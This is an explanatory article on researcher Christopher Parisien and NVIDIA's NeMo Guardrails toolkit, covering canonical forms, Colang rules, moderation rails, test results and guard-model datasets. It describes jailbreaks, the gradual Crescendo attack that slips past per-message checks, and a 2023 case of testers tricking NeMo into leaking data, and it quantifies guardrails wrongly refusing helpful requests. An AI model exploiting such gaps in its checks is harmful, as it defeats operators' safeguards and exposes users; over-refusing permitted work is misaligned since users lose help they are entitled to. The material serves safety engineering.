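# Christopher Parisien on NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails and Conversational AI Safety

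## Christopher Parisien's research and NVIDIA's 2023 promises for safer chatbots

Christopher Parisien is a computational linguist who manages research on conversational AI at NVIDIA, the American company best known for the chips that run AI systems. He works on the safety of chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from text and generate text, including replies and code, from a prompt. He and four co-authors wrote the 2023 paper on NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit that lets software developers place rules between a user and an LLM. These rules, called guardrails or rails, limit what the application may take in, say or do. An airline might use one to keep its chatbot from discussing politics or promising refunds that the airline does not give.

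Developers can also train limits into the model itself, and most large AI companies do. In much of their work, Parisien and his co-authors argue for adding limits outside the model, where each application's developer can read and change them.

Parisien earned a mathematics degree in 2006 at the University of Waterloo, where he worked on models of neural inhibition, the process by which one nerve cell quiets another. His master's thesis at the University of Toronto presented a statistical model for discovering grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from speech. His doctorate there, under Suzanne Stevenson, concerned how children learn verbs. On his student web page, from about 2011, he explained the problem with a made-up verb, in a complaint that it took an hour and a half to "glummox" a paper to an advisor. Listeners who have never heard the verb can tell that it has something to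 do with sending, because the words around it follow a pattern used with verbs of sending. Parisien used probabilistic topic models, which find recurring groupings in text, to show that a learner could pick up much of this structure from ordinary speech.

He then went into industry as a research scientist at Nuance, where he worked on virtual assistants and the understanding of clinical language. He was also chief technology officer of NexJ Health, a patient-centred health platform. According to *NVIDIA Lecture* (2025), the University of Waterloo's notice for a talk by him, he helped build the first generation of mainstream chatbots. An early NVIDIA author page, *Christopher Parisien*, describes him as an applied scientist working on conversational AI for healthcare. By July 2025 he was Senior Manager of Applied Research, leading work on safety, security and dialogue in LLMs. The latest dated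 evidence of him at the company is from April 2026, when *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the technical report on one of NVIDIA's open models, listed him among its safety contributors.

### Scripted chatbots and language models

Before LLMs, the designers of a chatbot for booking flights or checking bank balances usually listed every intent, or goal, that a user might have, and the software matched each message to one of them. Slides from a tutorial that Parisien co-authored, *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security Dialogue Rails* (2025), show how this works for a user who wants to fly to Boston tomorrow. The software first picks the intent, "book_flight", and then extracts the destination, Boston, and the date, 28 July 2025. Designers call these details entities or slots. A dialogue manager, which tracks the conversation and decides the next step, then compares them with a checklist. The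 origin city and the number of passengers are missing, so the chatbot asks for them.

A chatbot like this does only what its designers planned, which is an advantage if they work for a bank or a hospital. But it handles anything they did not plan for badly, a problem the slides call the "prison of structure". The structure also takes a lot of work to build and maintain. Sreedhar and Parisien (2022), in *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, point out that developers had to write grammar rules by hand or collect a large set of labelled messages, and then revise that work whenever the design changed.

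LLMs reverse this trade-off. They can respond to almost any wording of almost any request without a list of intents. But an LLM trained to be helpful also tends to help with requests unrelated to the business that deployed it, and it can state falsehoods fluently. The tutorial slides call the first tendency "over-pleasing" and add that the models cannot identify bad actors, so a user with a clever enough story can persuade a chatbot to ignore its instructions. The slides illustrate the harm from false statements with Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its website's chatbot had made up. A company would like a system that understands language as well as an LLM and follows instructions as reliably as the old dialogue manager.

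### Canonical forms and the 2022 experiment

The canonical form, a short natural-language paraphrase of what a message means, later connected Parisien's research to NVIDIA's 2023 promises for safer chatbots. It appears in his 2022 paper with Makesh Sreedhar, then an NVIDIA intern from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The term comes from semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into logical queries that a computer can run. In semantic parsing, experts write grammar rules that turn "what is the newest published article?" into "article that has the largest publication date", which is clumsy English but easy to convert into a query.

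Sreedhar and Parisien dropped the grammar and rewrote by hand the terse labels that chatbot designers already used, turning them into short phrases. For example, "check_balance" became "check balance in bank account". They reasoned that because LLMs learn from ordinary language, they should do better with labels that resemble it. They also wanted to avoid long labels, because wordy descriptions make a model more likely to produce spurious output.

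The LLM then has to write the right phrase, or canonical form, for each incoming message. For this, Sreedhar and Parisien used p-tuning, which leaves the LLM unchanged and trains only a prefix to the prompt. Their prefix had 100 "virtual tokens", lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were words, though they match no words in its vocabulary. A small second network with 14 million parameters produced these tokens. During training, the LLM received the prefix, a user's message, the word "intent:" and the correct canonical form, and the training procedure adjusted the small network to make that canonical form more probable. In use, the prompt stops at "intent:" and the LLM writes the canonical form.

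The generated phrase often differs by a word or two from every label on the designer's list, so a last step compares it with all the labels and picks the one closest in meaning. The design therefore still uses a closed list, but extending it takes the designer less work.

A model trained on flight bookings might have "buy flight roundtrip tickets" as one of its canonical forms. If a user writes "Get me a return trip on the bus", the model can combine the familiar pattern with the new word and produce "buy bus roundtrip tickets", even though it has had no training on buses. A listener works out "glummox" in a similar way.

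The gain over older methods was modest on kinds of request that appeared in training. The largest LLM in the experiment, a version of NVIDIA's Megatron-GPT with 5 billion parameters, correctly classified 95% of messages in the public Schema Guided Dialogue dataset. BERT-Large, an earlier language model that Sreedhar and Parisien fine-tuned for comparison, reached 88%, and the smallest Megatron-GPT reached 87%.

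The more interesting test held back whole domains. From Schema Guided Dialogue the pair removed bus and hotel bookings but left in flights and restaurants, which are close relatives. From a second dataset, of requests to a virtual assistant, they removed commands for internet-connected devices and for playing media, and left nothing similar behind. These are the accuracies of the 5-billion-parameter model, first with no examples from the new domain and then after a second round of p-tuning on a few:

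| Domain held back | Close relative in training | No examples | 10 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus booking | Flight booking | 78.7% | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Hotel reservation | Restaurant reservation | 46.7% | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| Connected devices | None | 2.2% | 75% | 87% |
| Media playback | None | 1.2% | 68% | 89% |

Without examples, the method works passably for buses, gets fewer than half of the hotel requests right and fails almost completely on connected devices, where the training data included no similar domain. A bigger model did not help there, and the smallest model scored highest, at 9.6%. Ten examples greatly improve the scores in every row, which is the most important result for someone building a chatbot, since almost anyone can write ten examples. The paper gives no BERT scores for the domains held back from training. Sreedhar and Parisien argue that a fine-tuned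 BERT can only choose among the labels it trained on. That is fair for the test without examples, but it leaves open how well BERT would have done with the same ten or fifty examples.

The 78.7% bus accuracy in the table also needs a caveat, because Sreedhar and Parisien settled on the wording behind it after the bus requests had gone wrong. In the first version of the experiment, the canonical form for a one-way flight search was "search tickets for flight one way". The models relied on the word "ticket", so they classified bus passengers' requests for tickets as flight searches. Accuracy on buses was 21% for the largest model and 8% for the smallest. Changing the phrase to "search for flights one way" raised it to 78.7% and 75.5%. Sreedhar and Parisien report this openly, but a designer with a really new domain would not have had the chance to revise the wording this way. Even with the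 original wording, ten examples from the bus domain recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing the smallest model to 76%.

They therefore advised designers to use the same verbs for similar actions, give the phrases parallel structure, and make them read like normal English. They imagined a publisher releasing one general p-tuned model, which a designer could adapt to a new application with a small set of example queries and a brief tuning job.

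### What NVIDIA promised in April 2023

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails on 25 April 2023, and canonical forms were central to it. NVIDIA's technical post for the launch described the classification of user intent as "the generation of a canonical form", a phrase also used in the 2022 paper's abstract. In place of the tuned prefix, the toolkit guides the LLM with stored example messages that resemble the user's, so developers do not have to train anything.

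Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice president of applied research, made the public promises in the company's announcement, *Right on Track*. Like Parisien, he was one of the toolkit paper's five authors. He described three kinds of guardrail. Topical guardrails keep an application on its subject, so that a customer service assistant does not answer questions about the weather. Safety guardrails "ensure" accurate and appropriate replies by filtering out unwanted language and allowing references only to credible sources. Security guardrails let the application connect only to outside software known to be safe. Cohen also wrote that NVIDIA had designed the toolkit to work with all LLMs, including ChatGPT, and that virtually any software developer could use it and write new rules "with a few lines of code".

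These promises are not equally strong. The promise that the toolkit works with all LLMs is technically plausible, because the toolkit sits outside the model and exchanges text with it. But the rules may not work equally well with every model, since the LLM still has to produce the right canonical form. A rule can indeed take only a few lines of code. NVIDIA's technical post has one for greetings that consists of a name, three sample greetings and a three-step exchange written in Colang, the company's language for describing conversations. Greetings are about the easiest case, though, and the trouble with "ticket" a year earlier had shown how much one word in a short rule can matter.

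The word "ensure" is the hardest to defend because neither of NVIDIA's two posts includes a measurement of how often a guardrail works. Cohen mentioned a South Korean mobile operator whose assistant had held 8 million conversations with customers, but the operator had built it with NeMo, NVIDIA's wider framework for training and tuning language models, so the number isn't evidence about guardrails. The outside praise in the announcement came from Harrison Chase, the creator of LangChain, and Reid Robinson, a product manager at Zapier. Both make software that the toolkit was meant to work with. Chase praised its convenience, saying that users could "easily" add guardrails to LangChain applications.

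Cohen's public statements about guardrails were mixed. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023) quotes him on companies that hesitate to use LLMs for fear of what the models might output: "The guardrails system solves that problem." Yet in his own announcement he called good guardrails a hard problem that would need a lot of ongoing research. The company's technical post was also more careful, making the testable and plausible claim that guardrails "can help" developers harden their applications. It presented them as a complement to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model towards answers that people prefer.

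Parisien does not appear in this coverage, and his recorded views are mostly in joint papers. His page in the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) lists nine publications from 2011 to 2025, all with co-authors.

### Lectures and the 2025 tutorial

The University of Waterloo announced a one-hour lecture for 4 February 2025, with Parisien as the only speaker. He was to introduce students to the main functions of NeMo Guardrails. According to the notice, his aim at NVIDIA was to bring trustworthy language models to large enterprises.

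That summer, Parisien took part in a larger piece of teaching, a tutorial in Vienna at the annual meeting of the ACL, the main scholarly society in his field. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025) describes the tutorial, given by ten researchers from NVIDIA and several universities and institutes. The tutorial's website, *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025), has a provisional three-hour schedule. It runs from lists of harm categories and the models that detect them, through attacks that poison a model's training data, to methods that steer a model's internal activity while it is writing. The schedule lists topics but not speakers, so it does not show which part Parisien taught.

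The tutorial aimed to go beyond single hostile prompts because real users hold conversations. It gave half an hour to dialogue, and the slides present three ways to keep a chatbot within its limits: a series of prompts around the LLM, as in NeMo Guardrails; further training of the LLM itself; and guard models, separate models that judge whether a message is harmful or off topic. The slides also cover attacks that unfold over several messages. In one, called Crescendo, the attacker opens with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, so that no single message looks alarming. The slides describe such attacks as very successful and difficult to detect, and call for better defences. In the tutorial's abstract, written two years after the launch, Rebedea, Parisien and their colleagues say that enforcing robust guardrails on LLMs "remains a challenge".

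## NeMo Guardrails: controlling a chatbot with rules outside the model

In *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), Rebedea, Dinu, Parisien and colleagues use the term "embedded rails" for limits that a company trains into its LLM. They argue for adding programmable rails, which a developer writes outside the model and which apply while the application runs.

They argue for programmable rails mostly because these give developers more control. An airline that uses another company's LLM cannot easily change how that company trained it, and each new embedded rail requires many human-labelled examples. With a programmable rail, the airline's own developers write the rule in a file that they and their colleagues can read. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a customer, they can look for the rule responsible and edit it that afternoon. If the airline switches to a cheaper LLM, it can keep the file.

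The simplest programmable rail is an instruction in the prompt, such as "do not discuss politics", and this was already the most common method in 2023. But it relies on the LLM to enforce the rule, even when a user tries to get around it. NeMo Guardrails moves part of the enforcement into ordinary software.

Parisien and his co-authors are much more cautious about the toolkit than the launch announcement, which used the word "ensure." They call the approach imperfect and advise developers not to rely on the toolkit alone if they can avoid it, especially for safety. They recommend using programmable rails to supplement embedded ones and testing them thoroughly before releasing an application. They present the toolkit's sample applications as demonstrations and warn against treating them as ready-made safety features.

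### How a message passes through the rules

This rule, in the first version of Colang, keeps an airline's chatbot from discussing politics:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Who should I vote for?"
  "What do you think of the prime minister?"
  "Is the new tax bill a good idea?"

define bot decline politics
  "I can help with flights and bookings, but I don't discuss politics."

define flow politics
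  user ask about politics
  bot decline politics
```

The "define user" block gives a canonical form, "ask about politics", and three sample messages that express it. The "define bot" block supplies a reply, and the flow connects that reply to the canonical form.

Suppose a passenger writes "Are the opposition's economic plans any good?", which matches none of the samples word for word. The runtime, the program that sits between the user and the LLM, handles it like this:

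1. It turns the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the stored samples whose numbers are closest.
2. It builds a prompt from a description of the chatbot, a sample conversation, the five closest samples with their canonical forms, and the conversation so far. The LLM continues the pattern by writing a canonical form for the new message. If all goes well, it writes "ask about politics".
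3. The dialogue manager looks for a flow that contains this form, finds the one above and takes the next step from it, "decline politics".
4. The chatbot replies. This rule includes the exact words, so the runtime sends them. Where a rule names only the step, the LLM writes a reply to fit it.

If no flow matches, the LLM proposes the next step, using the existing flows as a guide. For example, a chatbot with a flow for booking bus tickets may also handle a conversation about booking a flight sensibly, even though it has no rules for flights.

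Once the passenger's message has the form "ask about politics", ordinary software determines the outcome, and no argument from the passenger can change it. But an LLM has to assign that form, and the right choice isn't always obvious. In the paper's sample prompt, for a chatbot that answers questions about the US jobs report, the user asks how many unemployed people there were in March. The question resembles both a retrieved sample about this month's unemployment rate, which has the form "ask about headline numbers", and another about the long-term unemployed, which has the form "ask about household survey data".

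### Rails that check for harm and false statements

The politics rule is a topical rail because it steers what the chatbot talks about. Execution rails run code to check an input or output. The 2023 toolkit came with execution rails for moderation, fact-checking and hallucination (an LLM's tendency to make things up), and each sends an LLM a yes-or-no question.

NeMo Guardrails can moderate both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The input rail prompts an LLM to judge whether the user's latest message would make a language model break its moderation policies. The output rail prompts an LLM to judge whether the chatbot's reply is legal, ethical and harmless. The user sees the reply only if both checks pass. In the code printed in the paper, the output check fails if the LLM's answer contains the letters "no", so an answer of "I do not know" would block the reply.

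The fact-checking rail is for chatbots that look up documents before they answer. An LLM receives the retrieved passage and the draft reply and checks whether the passage alone supports the reply. A reply promising a refund that isn't in the airline's policy should fail this check. In the paper's example, when a reply fails, the runtime withdraws it and tells the user that the answer is unknown.

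When there is no document to check an answer against, the hallucination rail tests for consistency. The runtime sends the LLM the same question several times, with a setting that makes its answers vary, and compares one of the answers with the others. This can expose invented details, which tend to change from one answer to the next, but it would miss a falsehood that the LLM repeats every time, such as a popular misconception. In the example for this rail, the user still sees the answer, with a warning that it may be wrong.

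### What the 2023 tests measured

Rebedea and colleagues tested the topical rails on a public collection of messages to a bank. They turned its 77 intents into canonical forms with simple flows, and drew 231 test messages, at most three for each intent. This is how often each LLM produced the right canonical form when the runtime could draw on all the stored samples. "Similarity match" means that the evaluation also accepted a phrase close enough in meaning to the right one:

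| LLM | Exact match | Similarity match |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 77% | 82% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 76% | not reported |
| Falcon 7B instruct | 70% | 76% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 38% | 73% |
| Dolly v2 3B | 32% | 62% |

These models are long out of date, so the numbers are useful mainly for what they show about the design. The same rules worked about twice as well with text-davinci-003 as with gpt-3.5-turbo, although both came from OpenAI. The gap arose because gpt-3.5-turbo phrased its canonical forms too freely, and similarity matching fixed most of the problem. A developer who moves a file of rules to another LLM therefore has to test it again, and some moves aren't possible. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a 2025 version ruled out using advanced reasoning models with rails that script a dialogue.

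Accuracy also depended on the number of samples. With text-davinci-003, accuracy on the banking messages fell from 77% to 65% when the runtime had only three samples per canonical form, and to 50% when it had one. The greeting rule NVIDIA showcased at the launch had three. Developers can write a rule in a few lines of code, but a rule with more samples works better in a domain with 77 similar intents.

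These tests also measure only part of what staying on topic requires. Every test message belonged to one of the 77 intents, so the chatbot never had to recognise a request that fell outside them. Each message was also classified by itself, while a real user can move from a lost card to investment advice over twenty messages. The tests don't include the simpler alternative of a plain instruction in the prompt, so they can't show how much the guardrails add.

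Parisien and his co-authors tested the moderation rails on 200 prompts from two public datasets made by the AI company Anthropic. Half were harmful prompts with the highest ratings for getting past a model's training, and half were requests for help. Without rails, text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of the harmful prompts. The input rail raised this to 87% and both rails raised it to 97%, while refusals of the requests for help rose from none to 5%. The better-protected gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of the harmful prompts without rails. With both rails, it blocked about 99% and refused 2% of the requests for help.

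Refusing even 2% of helpful messages can mean many wrong refusals, because harmful messages are rare in most applications. Suppose a company receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. By itself, gpt-3.5-turbo would block 930 of those, and with the rails it would block 990. But the rails would also refuse 2% of the 999,000 helpful messages, or 19,980. That is 333 helpful messages refused for each extra harmful one blocked, and fewer than 5% of all the blocked messages would be harmful. With text-davinci-003, the rails would block 730 more harmful messages and refuse 49,950 helpful ones, or about 68 for each. A company whose chatbot could leak medical records might accept 333 wrong refusals for each extra harmful message blocked, but a shoe shop probably wouldn't.

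This calculation treats the measured rates as exact, but 200 prompts are too few to justify that. Two refusals among 100 helpful prompts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2% to 7%, or between 2,400 and 70,000 refusals for the imaginary company. The gain from 93% to 99% is a difference of about six prompts. Prompts chosen because they are highly successful attacks also differ from ordinary traffic, which includes many borderline messages, such as a passenger asking what happens to people who bring knives on board.

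The evidence for the other two rails is thinner. For fact-checking, the team took question-and-answer pairs with supporting passages and had text-davinci-003 rewrite half of the answers into similar ones that the passages did not support. Both OpenAI models judged about 80% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. For hallucination, the team wrote 20 questions with false premises, such as one asking when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Text-davinci-003 never declined to answer these, and the rail caught 70%. Gpt-3.5-turbo handled 65% properly without the rail and 95% with it, although the paper's appendix puts the gain at 25%. With only 20 questions, that discrepancy could come from a single question. Because every question had a false premise, the test could not measure how often the rail casts doubt on a correct reply.

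With all this checking, a reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as one without the toolkit. The runtime could not make the LLM calls at the same time, because the LLM needed the canonical form to work out the next step, and the next step to write the reply.

### Can an LLM apply rules reliably?

The part of a Colang flow that ordinary software handles is a firm rule, but the LLM's part is less certain. In *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a position paper that reviews three open-source toolkits, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue that the effectiveness of NeMo Guardrails depends heavily on the search for similar samples. The banking results support this, since accuracy fell by a third when the search had fewer samples to find. They also note that each rule in Colang and similar languages applies independently, so it is unclear what should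 happen when two rules conflict. For example, an airline might have one rule that declines political questions and another that answers questions about entry requirements. Both could apply when a passenger asks whether the government's new visa ban will last. Dong and colleagues think such toolkits provide only basic infrastructure, and that building a satisfactory guardrail with them takes the kind of systematic specification and testing that engineers use for cars and aircraft.

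Another weakness of the moderation rails is that the judge is itself an LLM, so a prompt that deceives the chatbot may also deceive the judge. In June 2023, outside testers manipulated a feature of NVIDIA's NeMo software into ignoring safety restraints and revealing private information, according to the Financial Times' *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023). The Decoder reported that NVIDIA said it had since fixed one of the causes.

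In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) also object that toolkits like this one typically check individual inputs and outputs, whereas in tutoring or therapy the harm often builds up over a conversation in which each reply looks acceptable. In one of their examples, a mental-health chatbot is instructed to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk of self-harm, but misses the risk because the signs accumulate over several messages. They add that the protection depends on the quality of each check, and that many of the checks are error-prone models.

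This is a strong objection to the moderation rails of 2023. The input rail's prompt contained only the latest message, so a gradual attack like Crescendo could pass every check until late in the conversation. The objection applies less well to flows, because the dialogue manager tracks the conversation across messages. But a flow can only follow a path that someone foresaw or that the LLM makes up by analogy. Ramnauth and colleagues instead propose a second model that watches the whole interaction and can filter or redirect the chatbot's replies. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They concede that it gives no absolute guarantee, and their point about error-prone checks also applies to the observer, since it is a model too.

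Tool calls are the one place where rules need no interpretation. An LLM agent carries out tasks by operating other software, and tool calls are the structured requests it sends to that software, each with a name and a set of values. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* explains that the toolkit can now test these requests with fixed expressions. For instance, a developer could forbid any refund above €200, and the check would compare two numbers without using an LLM. Such a rule can be completely reliable about the amount, but it can't be used to judge whether a €150 refund was deserved.

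Even then, the software around the rule has to work. NVIDIA's 2026 *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 include fixes for two faults. The toolkit had sometimes counted a check as passed when it could not read the safety model's verdict, and its server had returned a pass when the requested checks could not run on the messages it received.

### The toolkit in late 2026

NVIDIA now presents NeMo Guardrails as a library for agents as well as chatbots. The latest version, 0.25.0, came out on 19 November 2026. The pepy.tech download statistics page *nemoguardrails* lists 5.3 million total downloads and about 479,000 in the last 30 days. These include automated downloads by other software, so the number of people or companies using the library is unknown.

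Better evidence of use comes from firms that build with the toolkit. *NeMo Guardrails* (2025), an entry in the technology consultancy Thoughtworks' regular guide to software tools, records that the toolkit's rating rose from "Assess" in April 2024 to "Trial" a year later and "Adopt" in November 2025. Thoughtworks reported steady adoption by teams building anything from simple chatbots to complex agents. The business software company Red Hat includes the toolkit in OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI models. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) shows developers how to guard a bank's customer service agent, which might otherwise explain cheque fraud or how to bake a chocolate cake. The rails sit in a proxy that inspects the agent's requests, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. This is the portability that Parisien and his co-authors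 promised in 2023. None of these sources reports how often the rails fail in use.

Colang has developed more slowly. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*, the original version, Colang 1.0, deals mainly with text, cannot run several actions at once and slows down as the number of events in a conversation grows. Colang 2.0, a complete overhaul, can follow several flows in parallel and offers better support for voice and animated characters. It entered beta with version 0.9 of the toolkit and was still in beta in August 2026, when Colang 1.0 remained the default.

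Most of the recent work on speed avoids Colang. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines that can run a developer's rails. LLMRails runs Colang, including scripted dialogue, and stores the state of a conversation. IORails runs only checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls, and keeps no conversation state. It can check a user's message while the LLM is writing the reply, and discard the reply if the message fails, so users whose messages pass wait less. It can't do this when the application shows the reply word by word, or when a rail has to rewrite the message first, for example to hide a phone number.

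NVIDIA advertises that running up to five guardrails in parallel adds about half a second and makes policy compliance 1.5 times better, though the same page also gives the figure as 1.4. The delay is plausible, and for many applications it would be a big improvement on 2023, when guardrails tripled the wait. But the half-second figure covers only the checks, not the three-step dialogue. The compliance figure means little without a starting point, because compliance would be 1.5 times better whether it rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

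With the recommended settings, the toolkit uses IORails whenever that engine can run all the configured rails. IORails can now run more than three-quarters of the built-in checks, and it is the only engine that can run the checks on individual tools. It can't run the politics rule above, because that rule is a scripted dialogue. A developer who wants to use this faster engine and keep the chatbot from discussing politics needs another check, such as NVIDIA's guard model for off-topic messages.

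## Training separate models to check topic and harmful content

The 2023 moderation rails used a general-purpose LLM to judge each message, which was slow and expensive. Parisien and his co-authors have since worked mostly on guard models, which are smaller and specially trained.

Parisien and his co-authors trained separate models partly for speed and cost, but they also wanted data that any company could train on and models that each company could adapt to its own policy. Ready-made moderation services from OpenAI and Google had fixed lists of harms, so developers could not add categories for unusual problems. Meta's Llama Guard, an LLM trained to moderate, could handle new categories, but Meta did not release all its training data. The public data came with legal limits. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) point out in *AEGIS2.0* that GPT-4 generated 85% of the training examples in WildGuardMix,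 a large open dataset, and that this restricts the dataset's commercial use.

The obvious worry is that a small model trained on one team's examples will do well on that team's tests and badly elsewhere.

### Teaching a model to stay on topic

Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, built a dataset for keeping chatbots on topic. The rules are paragraphs of ordinary English, so a developer doesn't have to learn Colang. LLMs wrote nearly everything:

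1. An LLM proposed 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, including health, banking and taxes.
2. For each scenario it wrote instructions for a chatbot, covering the permitted subjects, the tone, the order of steps and awkward cases such as a user who has forgotten their ID.
3. It wrote two conversations per scenario that followed the instructions, 1,080 in all.
4. For each conversation it wrote five distractor turns, user messages meant to pull the chatbot away from its topic, and chose where to insert them. The correct reply was always the same apology, that the chatbot could only answer questions related to the scenario.

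Suppose a bank's chatbot is helping a customer replace a lost card. A request for a lentil soup recipe is an easy distractor, but a question about which savings account pays the most is harder because it is still about banking.

The team made one version of the data with gpt-4-turbo and another with Mixtral-Instruct, an open model, so that companies could use the second version commercially. They fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. All the tests used banking conversations, which they had kept out of the training data. For a harder test, two experts wrote five distractors by hand for each of 20 conversations. The last column of the table below shows results from that test.

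| Model | GPT-4's distractors refused | Experts' distractors refused | On-topic messages wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-turbo | 74% | 53% | 0.3% |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 47% | 5% | 0% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before this training | 23% | 10% | 0.9% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4 data | 99% | 75% | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral data | 99.8% | 95% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on Mixtral data | not reported | 81% | 0.5% |

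Training clearly helped, and a model with 8 billion parameters beat the version of gpt-4-turbo available at the time. But the size of the gap is uncertain because the scoring looked for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario", and the trained models had learned an apology containing both. A general model that politely steered the customer back to the topic in its own words could have been counted as failing.

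The drop from the second column to the third shows how easy the synthetic distractors were. About two-thirds of GPT-4's distractors left the main subject, like the soup recipe, while a third of the experts' did. The experts' distractors more often stayed close to the topic but broke a rule about tone or a forbidden subject. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest collecting hand-written distractors for training too. The harder test had only 100 distractors, written by two people trying to derail a chatbot in one domain, so it can't show how the models would treat real customers, who may drift off topic without noticing. Nearly all the models became easier to distract as conversations grew longer.

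The 43B topic model correctly handled 97% of SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts about severe harms, although the team had not trained it specifically for content moderation. It could treat a harmful request as another topic its instructions ruled out. This side result influenced the later work.

### The two Aegis datasets

The team relied much more on people for harmful content. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), which Parisien co-wrote, began with a safety taxonomy of 13 main harm categories and 9 rarer ones. The taxonomy separated harms that Llama Guard had combined, such as violence and hate. Twelve trained annotators labelled about 26,000 prompts and conversations, with at least three labels for each, and agreed about 74% of the time.

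The annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases. For example, a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might come from a worried parent or from someone planning to hurt somebody. The team trained two versions of Llama Guard on about 11,000 of the examples. The defensive version treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe and could be used in a children's app, while the permissive version treats it as safe and could be used in a chemistry tutor.

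The team scored these models mainly with F1, which combines the share of harmful messages a model catches with the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful. Most of the improvement was on the team's own test set, which used its own definition of harm. Training raised Llama Guard's score there from 62% to 85% in the defensive version. That version's score rose only from 58% to 64% on ToxicChat, an outside dataset, and fell from 76% to 68% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The permissive version did better on both outside datasets, at 68% and 77%.

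Ghosh and colleagues also proposed running several guard models together, with an algorithm that learns which one to rely on. They proved a limit on the algorithm's "regret", meaning its expected total error minus that of the best single model in hindsight. With K models and T messages, regret grows at most in proportion to √(T log K), so the average regret per message shrinks towards zero as T increases. The guarantee is only relative to the models being combined, so if all of them miss a type of attack, the combination will too. The algorithm also needs feedback on its verdicts, for example from a company's compliance team.

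*AEGIS2.0* revised both the list and the data. Its 12 core categories are:

- hate, harassment, threats and profanity
- violence, illegal weapons, controlled substances and criminal planning
- sexual content, sexual content involving minors, suicide and self-harm, and violations of privacy

Annotators could describe harms outside this list in their own words, and the team sorted the descriptions into nine finer categories: illegal activity, immoral or unethical content, unauthorised advice, political misinformation and conspiracy, fraud, copyright violations, high-risk government decisions, malware, and manipulation. Including these categories in the guard model's instructions made it slightly better at telling safe content from unsafe content.

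The dataset has 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with replies. The annotators had labelled whole conversations, so a conversation could be marked unsafe even when the reply was fine, as when a user asks how to build a bomb and the chatbot refuses. To label the replies in unsafe conversations, the team took the majority verdict of a "jury" of three open LLMs. In a stripped-down version of the model, removing the jury's labels cut F1 on replies from about 75% to 51% on one test and from 79% to 52% on another. One weakness of this method is that any bias the three LLMs share goes into the data.

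The resulting model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored about 87% on the team's own test, ahead of WildGuard (82% on prompts and 84% on replies). It averaged 81% over four tests on outside data, against 83% for WildGuard and 76% for Llama Guard 3, which Meta built on the same base model. That is a respectable result, particularly as three of those four tests resembled WildGuard's training data, and it is better evidence of generalisation than the first paper provided.

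Parisien and his co-authors then added the topic-following conversations to the training data and tested the model on categories it had not trained on. F1 rose from 72% to 75% for financial advice, 88% to 89% for legal advice, 90% to 94% for medical advice and 70% to 77% for requests for explicit images. A plausible reason is that each topic-following conversation has its own rules, so a model has to use the instructions to do well and can't rely on a memorised list of harms. The gains are modest, and the test prompts were synthetic.

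### What NVIDIA released

In January 2025, NVIDIA announced three NemoGuard services for use with NeMo Guardrails. One checks for harmful content, another keeps conversations on approved topics, and the third detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. NVIDIA said it trained the content safety service on the Aegis data. The topic control service does the same job as the models in *CantTalkAboutThis*, but NVIDIA did not say in the announcement what data it used to train that service or how it built the jailbreak detector.

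NVIDIA's announcement also gives no test scores. It called the Aegis data "one of the highest-quality" sources of its kind and said it had "over 35,000 human-annotated data samples". The paper reports 34,248 samples, and LLMs supplied many of the labels on replies. The announcement quotes satisfied customers, including a senior vice president at the retailer Lowe's who said "we ensure AI-generated responses are safe, secure and reliable". NVIDIA's 2023 launch used the same strong verb, "ensure". None of the customers reported how often the services missed a problem or blocked a reasonable request.

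### Letting a guard model reason first

Most guard models give a verdict immediately. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested whether it helps these models to write out their reasoning first. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, thousands of labelled examples and had it explain each label. After filtering out poor explanations, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to write an explanation and then give a verdict.

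They used standard safety tests and two tests of custom policies, some of which contradict the usual rules. For example, a game might allow slurs, and a law firm might need graphic descriptions of a crime. The scores are average F1:

| Version of the guard model | Standard tests | Custom policies | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 83.2% | 84.5% | 0.019 s |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1% | 85.4% | 0.026 s |
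| Full reasoning, about 15 sentences | 84.1% | 87.8% | 0.051 s |
| Trained both ways, reasoning switched off | 84.7% | 85.5% | about 0.019 s |

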